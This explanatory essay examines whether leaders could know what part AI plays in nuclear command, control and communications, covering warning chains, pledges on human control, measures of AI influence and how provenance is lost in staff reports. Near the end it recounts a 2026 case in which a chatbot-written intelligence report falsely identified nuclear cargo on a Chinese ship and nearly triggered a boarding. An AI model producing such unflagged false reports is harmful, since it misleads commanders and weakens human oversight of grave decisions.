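# Whether humans could know what role AI is playing in a nuclear crisis

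## From a missile warning to a launch decision, and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), a loose term for both older programs that apply fixed rules and newer ones that learn patterns from data or write text. They are putting some of it into NC3 itself and much more into the intelligence and planning systems around it. In a crisis, a leader may have minutes to act on what these systems produce. Whether a machine should ever hold launch authority has had far more attention than whether the leader, or anyone on the staff, could tell in that time what part AI had played.

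The United States is the best documented case. Its NC3 system grew piece by piece over seven decades. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components, from satellites to radio terminals aboard bombers. Many of these components also serve conventional forces.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025) distinguishes NC3 from NC2, a term writers often conflate with it. (Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to use AI to analyze drone video.) NC2, nuclear command and control, is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations through five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, deciding, directing forces and managing them. NC3 is the means by which people perform those functions.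 For example, a president weighing a strike is exercising NC2, and relies on NC3 for the satellite feed, the secure telephone line and the procedure for proving the president's identity. The difference matters here because governments' promises about AI mostly concern the president's authority, while AI software enters through the NC3 systems that support it.

### From sensor to order

Infrared satellites would be the first to detect an attack with intercontinental missiles, picking up the heat of the burning rocket motors within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track the missiles through the middle of their flight. The satellites and radars send their readings to command centres, where signal-processing units search them for signs of a launch. If a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold, the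 system generates an alert automatically. In the United States, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, it does so only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Software has therefore already filtered and matched the raw data before an officer sees an alert.

People then have to judge how far to trust the alert. Decision-support systems (software that gathers or analyses information, or proposes actions, for a human decision-maker) calculate each missile's path, likely point of impact and time to target. They also compare the tracks with intelligence databases for signs that the alert is genuine or false. Analysts check the output, but Saltini and colleagues write that the time is so short that pre-configured software does much of the calculation and flags whatever is most urgent.

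If the warning survives this, a series of conference calls begins. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows these calls through an imagined Russian first strike. Participants use the first calls to assess the warning data. The process has sometimes stopped there, as in 1979, when a training tape set off a call. As the evidence of a launch grows stronger, participants hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate a response. In the final calls, they oversee the sending of orders. The calls connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Nebraska responsible for nuclear forces. Each call follows a script so that participants share the critical facts quickly and someone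 records the decisions.

Senior advisers present the options to the president. A military aide, always close by, carries the briefcase that holds the war plans. Most options come from a library of prepared strikes, but STRATCOM can also tailor new ones to the crisis as it develops, a practice it calls adaptive nuclear planning. The president alone decides, and proves their identity with codes from a card. The command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted message. Crews in silos, submarines and bombers check it against sealed codes before acting, with two people working together.

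Those last checks are strict, but they test only the order. A missile crew can confirm that the president sent it, but has no way to tell whether the warning behind it was sound, or who or what produced that warning. Any doubt about AI's role has to come up earlier, somewhere between the sensors and the president.

### How long it takes

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. The US government does not publish how many of those minutes it allots to each step. Suppose, for illustration, that assessing the warning and assembling the conference take five minutes, and that sending and carrying out the order take another five. A 30-minute warning would then leave 20 minutes for the briefing, questions and decision, and a 15-minute warning would leave five. A missile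 from a submarine close to the coast may leave none. In the 15-minute case, anyone who wants to know whether a model produced the confidence figure on the screen has to ask within those five minutes, while the people who would have to answer are also explaining what the options would do.

The time to decide is this short only if the president intends to launch before the missiles land. Hays sets out three possible policies: launching once the warning is unambiguous, launching after the first detonations, or riding out the attack and responding afterwards. US plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately leaves open which it would follow. A president willing to wait has more time to ask questions, but fewer people may be left to answer them, and fewer communication links may still work.

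A crisis can also build slowly, and Shanahan points out that leaders may then have days or weeks. Hays's imagined war starts with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to corrupt AI training data. Diplomacy collapses, Russia disperses its mobile missiles, and US satellites detect ambiguous heat signatures although nobody has launched anything. American forces move to higher alert levels while analysts combine intelligence from many sources and prepare advice for the president. In a crisis like this, staff have time to ask where a judgement came from, but they also have far more to ask about, including estimates of enemy forces, readings of enemy intentions, translated intercepts and draft plans.

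AI's role is probably hardest to know when the slow case leads into the fast one, as when a two-week crisis ends in a fifteen-minute warning. The president then interprets the warning through a view of the adversary that two weeks of briefings have shaped. If AI helped shape that view, nobody is going to re-examine the briefings while missiles are in the air.

### What AI does now

The amount of AI already in the nuclear enterprise depends partly on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, say automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. They include the rule-based programs that identify a launch from sensor data and pass it to human operators for validation. Shanahan, writing in the same month, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or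 formal decision procedures. Some of this disagreement is over terms, since a fixed rule for spotting a rocket plume is very different from a trained model that weighs evidence.

Mishra and Reiner also describe Pathfinder, a system already in use at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators can now assess threats faster than when the data sat in separate systems and nobody could see all of it together. This is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's sentence unless Pathfinder is treated as adjacent to NC3 rather than part of it, and that boundary is unclear because so many components of the network also have non-nuclear uses.

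Most published work on the sensor side aims to reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that existing warning systems are semi-automated and rely on people to interpret incoming data. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi lists other possible uses, such as comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or identifying a faulty sensor from its odd readings. These uses could improve warnings, and Hays thinks well-designed AI could make the warning data certain enough to leave more time for the conferences, with more people on the line. Agahi worries that a system may detect a launch reliably but still lack the political and military context needed to tell a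 threat from a test.

The most concrete sign of where data fusion is heading came in September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports, look for connections beyond what human analysts could find, and issue alerts with confidence scores. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The alerts should work whether an analyst handles them, a person only supervises, or another machine acts on them directly. This is a request to industry, not a fielded system, and it concerns missile defence and threats in space rather than nuclear decisions. But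 warning officers need to know about the same missiles, and if such alerts ever reached them, they would see a single score drawn from many sources, some too secret for everyone in the room to open.

The use of AI is further along in intelligence analysis and planning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some nuclear work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department's effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI for analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a planning tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own.

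This is reassuring about the narrow case in which a model sits between the radar and the president, but less so about the slow crisis, because intelligence analysis and planning would fill those days. An assessment of whether Russia is bluffing can affect what a president believes without passing through a certified NC3 computer.

General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with AI subordinate to human authority. He also saw opportunities to adopt it in the nuclear systems architecture. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, had not mentioned AI, and Mishra and Reiner read the change as a sign of momentum. Cotton's remarks are also slightly at odds with Shanahan's claim that no state intends direct integration. Salem, in *STRATCOM*,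 reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the military is modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll also said that the United States must protect the integrity of the information underlying operational decisions. That is related to the question of what shaped a decision, but keeping an adversary from tampering with information is a different task from telling a commander which of the United States' own programs produced it.

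### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the public literature on AI in NC3 is inference. Saltini and colleagues say they relied on it because so much is classified. For example, they conclude from STRATCOM's stated priorities that the next version of a new Navy data link will probably include AI, though the manufacturer does not mention it. They also call it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. That second inference is weak. The laboratories research warheads and nuclear security, so a model being tested at Los Alamos is poor evidence about the software in a command post in Omaha.

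It is also unclear how anyone would measure whether such AI is reliable enough. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry it out in time. It rates the radio connection between airborne command posts and missile silos as satisfactory at 99 per cent and unacceptable below 96 per cent. These measures cover only what happens after a launch order is given, and the calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes that the order was valid and properly issued. Hayes finds that the newer measures AI would require, such as the reliability of an algorithm, remain opaque to the public.

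Nuclear command systems are hard to explain as well as secret. General John Hyten, who commanded STRATCOM before Cotton, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, and that he could not effectively explain why the system worked so well. That system ran on fifty-year-old hardware and contained no machine-learning models.

The traditional answer to such doubts is certification, a formal process to ensure that a system behaves exactly as intended and adds no ambiguity to the chain of command. The current warning satellites are certified. But according to Hays, the military is fielding new networks of many smaller, partly commercial sensors faster than anyone has worked out how to certify them for nuclear use. He asks how much weight their lower-quality data should carry, and how assurance is affected when AI tools help fuse that data. The certification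 rules are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover a model that changes with retraining.

The public knows even less about other nuclear states. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler and has little old hardware, so Saltini and colleagues expect new technology to be quicker to install there. India and Pakistan have smaller, more centralised systems under collective bodies, with command hubs close to their political capitals and fewer backups if one fails. None of this shows how much AI any of the four uses. Shanahan says the line between nuclear and conventional systems is less clear in some nuclear states than in the United States, so even their own officials might find it hard to list the uses of AI in their nuclear systems.

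### What governments have promised

The main US commitment dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which says the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This means a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. Cotton repeated the commitment in 2025. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar pledge in a 2022 UN working paper that does not mention AI. The State Department put the same language into a draft of its declaration on the responsible military use of AI but later removed it, and the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

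In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, but Scharre and Depp consider it a valuable first step, and in June 2026 it was still the main progress among nuclear states that they reported since early 2024. Congress stated as policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still described human control as a broad political principle that agreements had yet to turn into operational safeguards.

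On a generous reading, the word "informing" in the American pledge covers the warning officer and the intelligence analyst as well as the president. The pledge requires a person to be present, but it does not require that person, or anyone further up, to know what the software did. Suppose an analyst approves a machine-written summary of intercepted messages. The summary goes into an assessment, an officer briefs the assessment, and the president decides. A human has approved every step and the United States has kept its pledge, yet the president may not know that a program chose which intercepts to summarise.

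Approval is also a weaker check than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine has not flagged. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst in a nuclear crisis, when time is short, evidence is ambiguous and stress is extreme.

Shanahan is more concerned about AI in the systems next to NC3 than about the automation of launch authority, a danger he considers well understood and fairly easy for governments to prohibit. These neighboring systems include surveillance sensors, conventional weapons, information networks and the text-writing tools that federal agencies have begun to try out, whose output can enter nuclear planning without attribution. He warns that even if a state carefully monitors the AI inside its formal nuclear systems, the people who make nuclear decisions may not know that AI elsewhere is shaping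 their understanding of events. He wants national leaders to understand what role, if any, AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive, and he wants the studies that would make this possible to begin now, since a real crisis may leave no time to ask.

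## What it means to know AI's role

Shanahan wants leaders to understand what role AI played, which involves at least four questions. Suppose that in the second week of a crisis a senior officer receives a one-page assessment giving a 65 per cent chance that the adversary is preparing a nuclear strike.

The easiest thing to find out is presence, which is whether anyone used AI in producing the page. It is harder to find out place, which is the claims or options the AI worked on, such as the translation of an intercepted order or the count of missile launchers in a satellite picture. Influence is how far the judgement or decision differs from what it would have been without the AI, for example whether the page would have said 30 per cent. Soundness is whether the evidence the AI had justified believing its output.

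The officer can have a full answer to one of these questions and no answer to the next. An officer who reads "prepared with the help of AI tools" at the foot of the page learns that AI was used, but not whether it counted launchers or corrected the spelling. The analysts might add that a model found 14 launchers outside their garrison. The officer would then know where AI was used, but not whether the analysts would have written 65 per cent anyway, perhaps because a human source had already told them the same thing. Even if the analysts are sure that the count raised their estimate from 30 to 65 per cent, some of the 14 launchers may be decoys.

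The questions are ordered by difficulty, but a later one can sometimes be answered without answering an earlier one. For example, an output may plainly deserve belief even if nobody knows whether anyone paid attention to it. The questions also call for different evidence. Presence and place are facts that somebody could have recorded at the time. Influence depends on a hypothetical, the judgement the same people would have reached without the machine. Judging soundness requires access to the evidence and the competence to assess it.

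An AI's report can also be sound but false. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin discusses the 1979 false alarm caused by a training tape. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI combining that data would almost certainly have reported an attack. The evidence it had would have justified that report. Only someone able to look beyond the sensor data could have found the mistake.

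### Four awkward cases

Staff in nuclear command organisations write many reports, and Lin thinks they almost certainly use word processors that suggest how to finish a word. He calls this an "entirely uncontroversial" use of AI. A program that only puts a report into the standard format is much the same. AI is present throughout the document, since it handled every line, but it has almost no influence. If staff had to disclose any use of AI, a report formatted this way would carry the same notice as one whose main judgement came from a model.

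Now take a program that sorts 4,000 intercepted messages and passes 40 to an analyst. Among those it drops is one in which an enemy commander describes the movement of missiles as an exercise. The analyst knows that AI is present, because she switched the filter on. But the page she writes has no sentence that anyone could mark as the AI's work, because what the AI did was leave something out. The influence may be decisive. To discover it, somebody would have to read the other 3,960 messages and then redo the analysis. Careful checking of the 40 does not help, since all of them may be accurate. (A military option that never reaches the list raises the same difficulty.)

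The third case is harder to think about. A human analyst and a model examine the same suspected launch without seeing each other's work, and both report an attack. If either were removed, the officer would still hear "attack" from the other, so on the definition above neither influenced the conclusion. That seems wrong, because the officer would have heard nothing if both had been silent.

One proposed solution is to count how many other things would have to change before a given contributor became decisive. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes the rule, which gives the contributor a share of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest such number. Here, silencing either source would make the other decisive, so N is 1 and each gets a half. The rule is more a convention for dividing credit than a discovery about what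 moved the officer.

The model may also have changed the officer's confidence. Suppose the officer began by thinking attack and no attack equally likely, and that either report alone would raise the probability of an attack to 80 per cent. If the two sources err independently, hearing both raises it to 94 per cent. In that case, the model's report adds 14 percentage points to the officer's confidence without changing the conclusion. This matters if some step, such as advising the president to launch, requires more than 80 per cent confidence. The increase would be much smaller if the two sources shared a fault.

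Older rule-based software brings back the dispute over what counts as AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes the "AI effect", in which people reserve the term "AI" for what computers cannot yet do. Once a program can do it, they call it software, as happened with chess. Two competent engineers could therefore give an officer opposite but defensible answers about whether the same launch-detection rule is AI.

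Horowitz's main historical example shows that ruling out AI involvement would offer little reassurance. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported that instead. Oko used no machine learning, so a truthful answer that no AI was involved would not have revealed the error.

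Lin calls machine learning just another way of programming a computer, but he points to one important difference. A person can, at least in principle, follow how conventional code turns input into output, while a trained model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. This difference affects how anyone could check whether a program is sound, and it has little to do with whether the program is called AI. So an officer would probably learn more by asking whether a program selected, scored or wrote something, and whether anyone can explain why it did so, than by asking whether the program was AI.

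### Putting a number on influence

Psychologists who study advice have a simple measure of influence. In their standard experiment a "judge" makes an estimate, hears from an "adviser" and then makes a final estimate. The measure is called the weight of advice, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits it to Harvey and Fischer:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

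If an officer puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent, learns that the machine's estimate is 80, and settles on 65, the officer has moved 45 of the 60 points towards the machine's estimate. The weight on the advice is therefore 45/60, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it outright. A negative weight means the officer moved away from the advice, which may be a sign of distrust.

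*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that, if people average their own view with the adviser's, an officer who gives the machine's advice a weight of 0.75 treats the machine as three times as precise as the officer's own first estimate (0.75 ÷ 0.25). Whether that is too much depends on the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a rule of thumb that a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate.

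Some researchers use a simpler measure, the share of cases in which people switch from their first answer to the AI's. A probability of attack is an estimate on a scale, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that, of the usual measures, only the weight of advice also works for such estimates.

Calculating the weight an officer gave the machine's estimate requires the officer's own first estimate. Suppose the record shows only that the machine's estimate was 80 and the officer's final estimate was 65. The weight was 0.75 if the officer started at 20, 0.5 if the officer started at 50, and zero if the officer had already reached 65 alone. An officer who has seen the machine's estimate cannot easily return to an uninfluenced opinion, so somebody has to record the officer's first estimate before the machine's appears.

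Even with a good record, the measure is undefined in some cases and misleading in others. If the officer and the machine both start at 80 per cent, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no score when they agree from the outset. When they nearly agree, a small change can produce a large score. An officer who goes from 79 to 82 after hearing 80, for example, scores 3. The measure can also mislead when probabilities are low, as they nearly always are in missile warning. An officer who goes from 1 per cent to 10 after the machine says 60 scores only 0.15, yet now thinks an attack is ten times as likely.

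The weight also doesn't show whether the advice changed the decision. Suppose the staff will raise the alert level if an officer's estimate exceeds 50 per cent. The officer who went from 20 to 65 per cent crossed that threshold because of the machine. An officer who went from 60 to 75 per cent after the same advice also has a weight of 0.75, but the staff would have raised the alert anyway.

When nobody recorded people's judgements before they saw the AI's advice, researchers can compare people who received the advice with people who didn't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) did this for data in which participants saw the AI's recommendation from the start. For each case, the researchers treated the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI as the most the advice could have changed, then measured how far the aided group's average decision had shifted from the unaided group's. If 60 per cent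 of unaided people disagree with the AI and only 30 per cent of aided people do, the advice changed half of the decisions it could have changed. When the unaided group agreed unanimously with the AI, the researchers set the figure to zero, so this method also can't detect influence when people would have agreed with the AI anyway.

The two approaches measure slightly different things. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, investors chose a portfolio, received one of two AI recommendations and could then revise their choice. The average individual weight on the advice was 0.41, counting the 77 people who changed nothing. A comparison between the groups that received different recommendations gave 0.368. The individual weight scales each revision by that investor's distance from the advice, while the group figure estimates the average effect of switching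 the recommendation. The drawback of the group approach in a nuclear crisis is that nobody can rerun the crisis without the AI. Exercises with and without the AI could show how much it tends to influence similar staffs, but not how much it influenced the staff in the actual crisis.

Engineers have come at influence from the other side, by asking how much the human adds. Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is almost certain has an entropy close to zero. For a machine that classifies something and a person who then decides, the measure is:

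responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action taken and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. The score is 1 if knowing the output doesn't help predict what the person will do, and 0 if it makes the action fully predictable.

Suppose a machine's outputs are evenly split between "attack" and "no attack", and the officer follows either one 90 per cent of the time. The total uncertainty about the officer's decision is one bit, and about 0.47 of a bit remains once the machine's output is known, so the officer scores 0.47. At 99 per cent agreement the score is about 0.08. By this measure, an officer who overrules the machine once in a hundred cases contributes very little, even with full authority to overrule it every time.

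Douer and Meyer applied it to a simplified weapon whose operator has the final word on every target. The operator's share fell below 20 per cent once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from lookalikes, and was close to zero once the machine was more than three times as good. They conclude that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading, which bears directly on the American pledge. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports their later laboratory work, in which the model predicted people's behaviour fairly well.

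But a low score does not show that the machine influenced anyone. An officer and a machine could each be right 99.5 per cent of the time while working from separate sensors and never communicating. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree in about 99 per cent of cases because both are usually right. This officer scores 0.08, the same as one who copies the machine's output in 99 cases out of 100. The calculation uses only how often each pair of output and action occurs, and those frequencies are the same for both officers.

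In this simple set-up the score is one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, an established measure of association, and association does not show what caused what. It also does not require agreement. An officer who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score zero, because the output would fully predict the action. This is not an error by Douer and Meyer, who set out to measure what the human uniquely contributes, but it means a command cannot use the score to tell whether an officer deferred to the machine.

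The measure also assumes a stable system and enough repeated cases to estimate the probabilities, whereas a nuclear crisis is a single case. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that the calculation is not feasible for a single past event and offer a substitute that compares three beliefs: one based on the machine's output alone, one based on the person's own evidence alone, and one based on both. The closer the combined belief is to the one based on the person's own evidence, the larger the person's share of responsibility.

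In their worked example, one event in five is a real signal. The machine reports a signal, which on its own implies a 72 per cent probability that the signal is real. The person's own observation implies 1 per cent. Combined correctly, the two give 8 per cent, and the person's share of the information is 79 per cent, although the machine is the better detector overall. The person rejects the signal, which turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer still rate the decision as entirely reasonable, because the signal would be real in only 8 per cent of such cases.

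A board of inquiry might find this useful. However, the method assumes that the person combined the evidence rationally, because investigators can usually see only what someone did, not what they believed. It therefore measures how much the machine should have influenced the officer, so an officer who had stopped looking at the radar would get the same score as one who was still checking it. When the machine's evidence and the person's evidence point to the same probability, the formula gives 0.5, which again divides the credit without showing whether either influenced the other.

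The weight of advice is therefore the more promising of the two for a real crisis. It requires one extra number per judgement, which staff could write down.

### Whether reliability is enough

People who have worked in government may object that no president has ever known which analyst wrote which paragraph, who talked whom out of a caveat, or which spreadsheet produced the casualty figure, and that nobody computes an analyst's weight of advice. Presidents rely on institutions because they are usually right, and General Hyten relied on a command system that he could not explain. If a program is usually right too, why should its role need special scrutiny?

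Philosophers have worked out a version of this position. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time, and that nobody needs to see inside it. Durán compares such an algorithm to a microscope, which people trust because of the optics used to build it, the skill of its users and a scientific community able to accept or reject what they observe. The idea comes from Alvin Goldman's general theory of justified belief, and *Grounds for trust* (2019) had already applied it to computer simulations.

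Durán also has a good argument that looking inside an AI system can be useless. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, and it scored about 95 per cent on their measure of accuracy. Knowing exactly which facial features the network used would still give no reason to believe that a particular man was a criminal. Similarly, a complete account of where AI was involved in producing a warning would not make the warning well founded.

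Peter W. Singer, who considers fears about AI and nuclear weapons exaggerated, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that political leaders are far too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine's advice against it, especially on the most important decision of their lives. He also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear war. They need it to find moving targets in a fast conventional war, but nuclear targets are large and planners have usually chosen them long before.

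Horowitz, who presents both sides, notes that militaries want their systems to work. The difficulty of validating AI is one of the main reasons the American military has been slow to adopt it. Tired or badly trained people also make lethal mistakes, and a program that recognises a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. He also warns of a "trust gap", a period in which people trust a technology less than it deserves. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. On this view, telling an officer that a warning came from AI could do harm, because the officer might discount a true warning.

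Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued in a January 2025 debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* that every minute people spend working out what is happening is one less minute for making the decision. Even Shanahan grants that some of AI's incremental effects might not differ much from what happened before AI.

Much of this is right, but Singer's argument about confident leaders overlooks that a president can refuse to defer to a machine only if the president knows it is giving the advice. The assessment in the officer's hand carries the name of an intelligence agency. Singer is also more worried than his title suggests. He expects AI to make human miscalculation more likely, through deception and through errors that overconfident people fail to catch.

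The usual reply to the appeal to reliability is that nobody can measure how reliable an AI would be in a nuclear crisis. Paul Scharre, who argued against Mineiro in the debate, asked what the training data for nuclear war would be. There is none, and his opponents agree. Singer says so in almost the same words, and Horowitz notes that developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm on simulated attacks. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) makes the general point that a military AI can do well in development and then meet entirely new patterns of data in a real conflict. Scharre's worst case is a system that performs well throughout peacetime, so that people stop checking it, and then fails in a crisis.

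As stated, this reply would also rule out trust in every warning officer and every satellite, because they lack real cases too. Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack, and neither had the people who wrote Oko's software. Scharre answered that people adapt to novelty and AI cannot. His claim was about the systems of early 2025, and it has held up much less well than his point about data.

The reply also treats reliability as one thing. Regular rocket tests and satellite launches let engineers measure how well a program detects real plumes, and every quiet day tests whether it raises false alarms. These tests are informative but limited. Suppose a program has run for 3,000 days without a false alarm. By a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials without a failure), its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in a thousand days. A two-week crisis would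 then carry a risk of a false alarm of up to 1.4 per cent, even if crisis days were like quiet ones. Crisis days would be different, because forces would be moving and an adversary might be trying to deceive the sensors.

Judgements of intent are much harder to check. Lin argues that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against some ground truth, and he considers AI poorly suited to subjective tasks such as determining intent. There is no large set of past crises labelled by whether the adversary was bluffing. This lack of cases is a serious objection to a program that helps to write an estimate such as "65 per cent", but only a minor one to a program that detects rocket plumes.

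Durán supplies most of a better reply. He concedes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. He also argues that a reliable algorithm needs more than accuracy. It needs sound technical practice, a basis in accepted knowledge, and open argument and replication by other people. Secrecy makes such argument and replication scarce in nuclear command. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) is more cautious still, claiming that a reliable process gives defeasible reasons to use its output, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn.

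A record of reliability therefore applies to a particular program doing a particular job under particular conditions. Anyone relying on it has to know that this program produced this claim and that today's conditions resemble those in the record. That requires knowing whether AI was used and where. Relying on human analysts requires similar knowledge. The president does not know who wrote the paragraph, but somebody at the agency does and can telephone the author.

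Influence matters as well, because even an officer who knows a program's record perfectly cannot work out what to believe from that record alone. Suppose a warning program catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one quiet period out of a thousand. If the officer thought beforehand that the chance of an attack was one in 10,000, an alarm should raise it to about 9 per cent. If two weeks of alarming briefings had raised the officer's earlier estimate to one in ten, the same alarm should raise it to 99 per cent. Nearly all of that difference comes from the briefings. If a model wrote part of them, an officer who knows only that the warning program is reliable has not checked the model that helped produce the difference.

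The objection is therefore correct that a president does not need to know how much influence each program had. For a plume detector with a long record on real launches, people mostly need to know how reliable it is. But for assessments that build up over a slow crisis, someone the president can reach must be able to tell which programs produced which claims.

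## How the trace of AI is lost before a report reaches commanders

Identifying which program produced a claim requires the claim's provenance, the record of where the information came from and what people and machines did to it. For the model's count of 14 launchers outside their garrison, a full record would give the satellite, the time of the picture, the version of the model and the name of the analyst who looked at the result. All of this exists on the day of the count, but it may never reach the president, even if nobody hides it.

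Most of the trace of AI is lost through ordinary office work. A staff officer who cuts a twelve-page report to one page keeps the judgement the reader asked for and drops the account of how the analysts reached it. By the third summary, "a model counted 14 vehicles that look like launchers" can easily become "14 launchers have dispersed".

Displays that merge data have a similar effect. NORAD's Pathfinder is useful partly because operators no longer have to keep track of each sensor feed. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Katrina Manson, who has written a book about Project Maven, said a colonel on the Maven team pushed for a digital battlefield map with built-in AI. A symbol on such a map can look the same whether a radar operator or a vision model put it there. Designers can let users click on a symbol to see its source, but a user who has ten minutes to review a hundred symbols won't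 check many of them.

Armed forces also write reports in standard formats so that readers can quickly find the date, place and judgement, but this makes careful and careless reports look alike. When a later report cites the first one, a reader who follows the reference finds the command that issued it, but not the chatbot an analyst used there. Several reports that cite the same one may also look like independent confirmation. Human warnings can disappear too. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* lists an analyst's missed note among the failures behind the 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

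### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which CNN published on 18 September and which relies on four anonymous sources.

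The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's story in detail, the analyst had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and got the cargo wrong. Next, the analyst had AI rewrite this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and sent it out.

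Commanders treated the report as accurate. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints a long passage of CNN's text, in which armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only "just before the planned operation". They found that the analyst had generated it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

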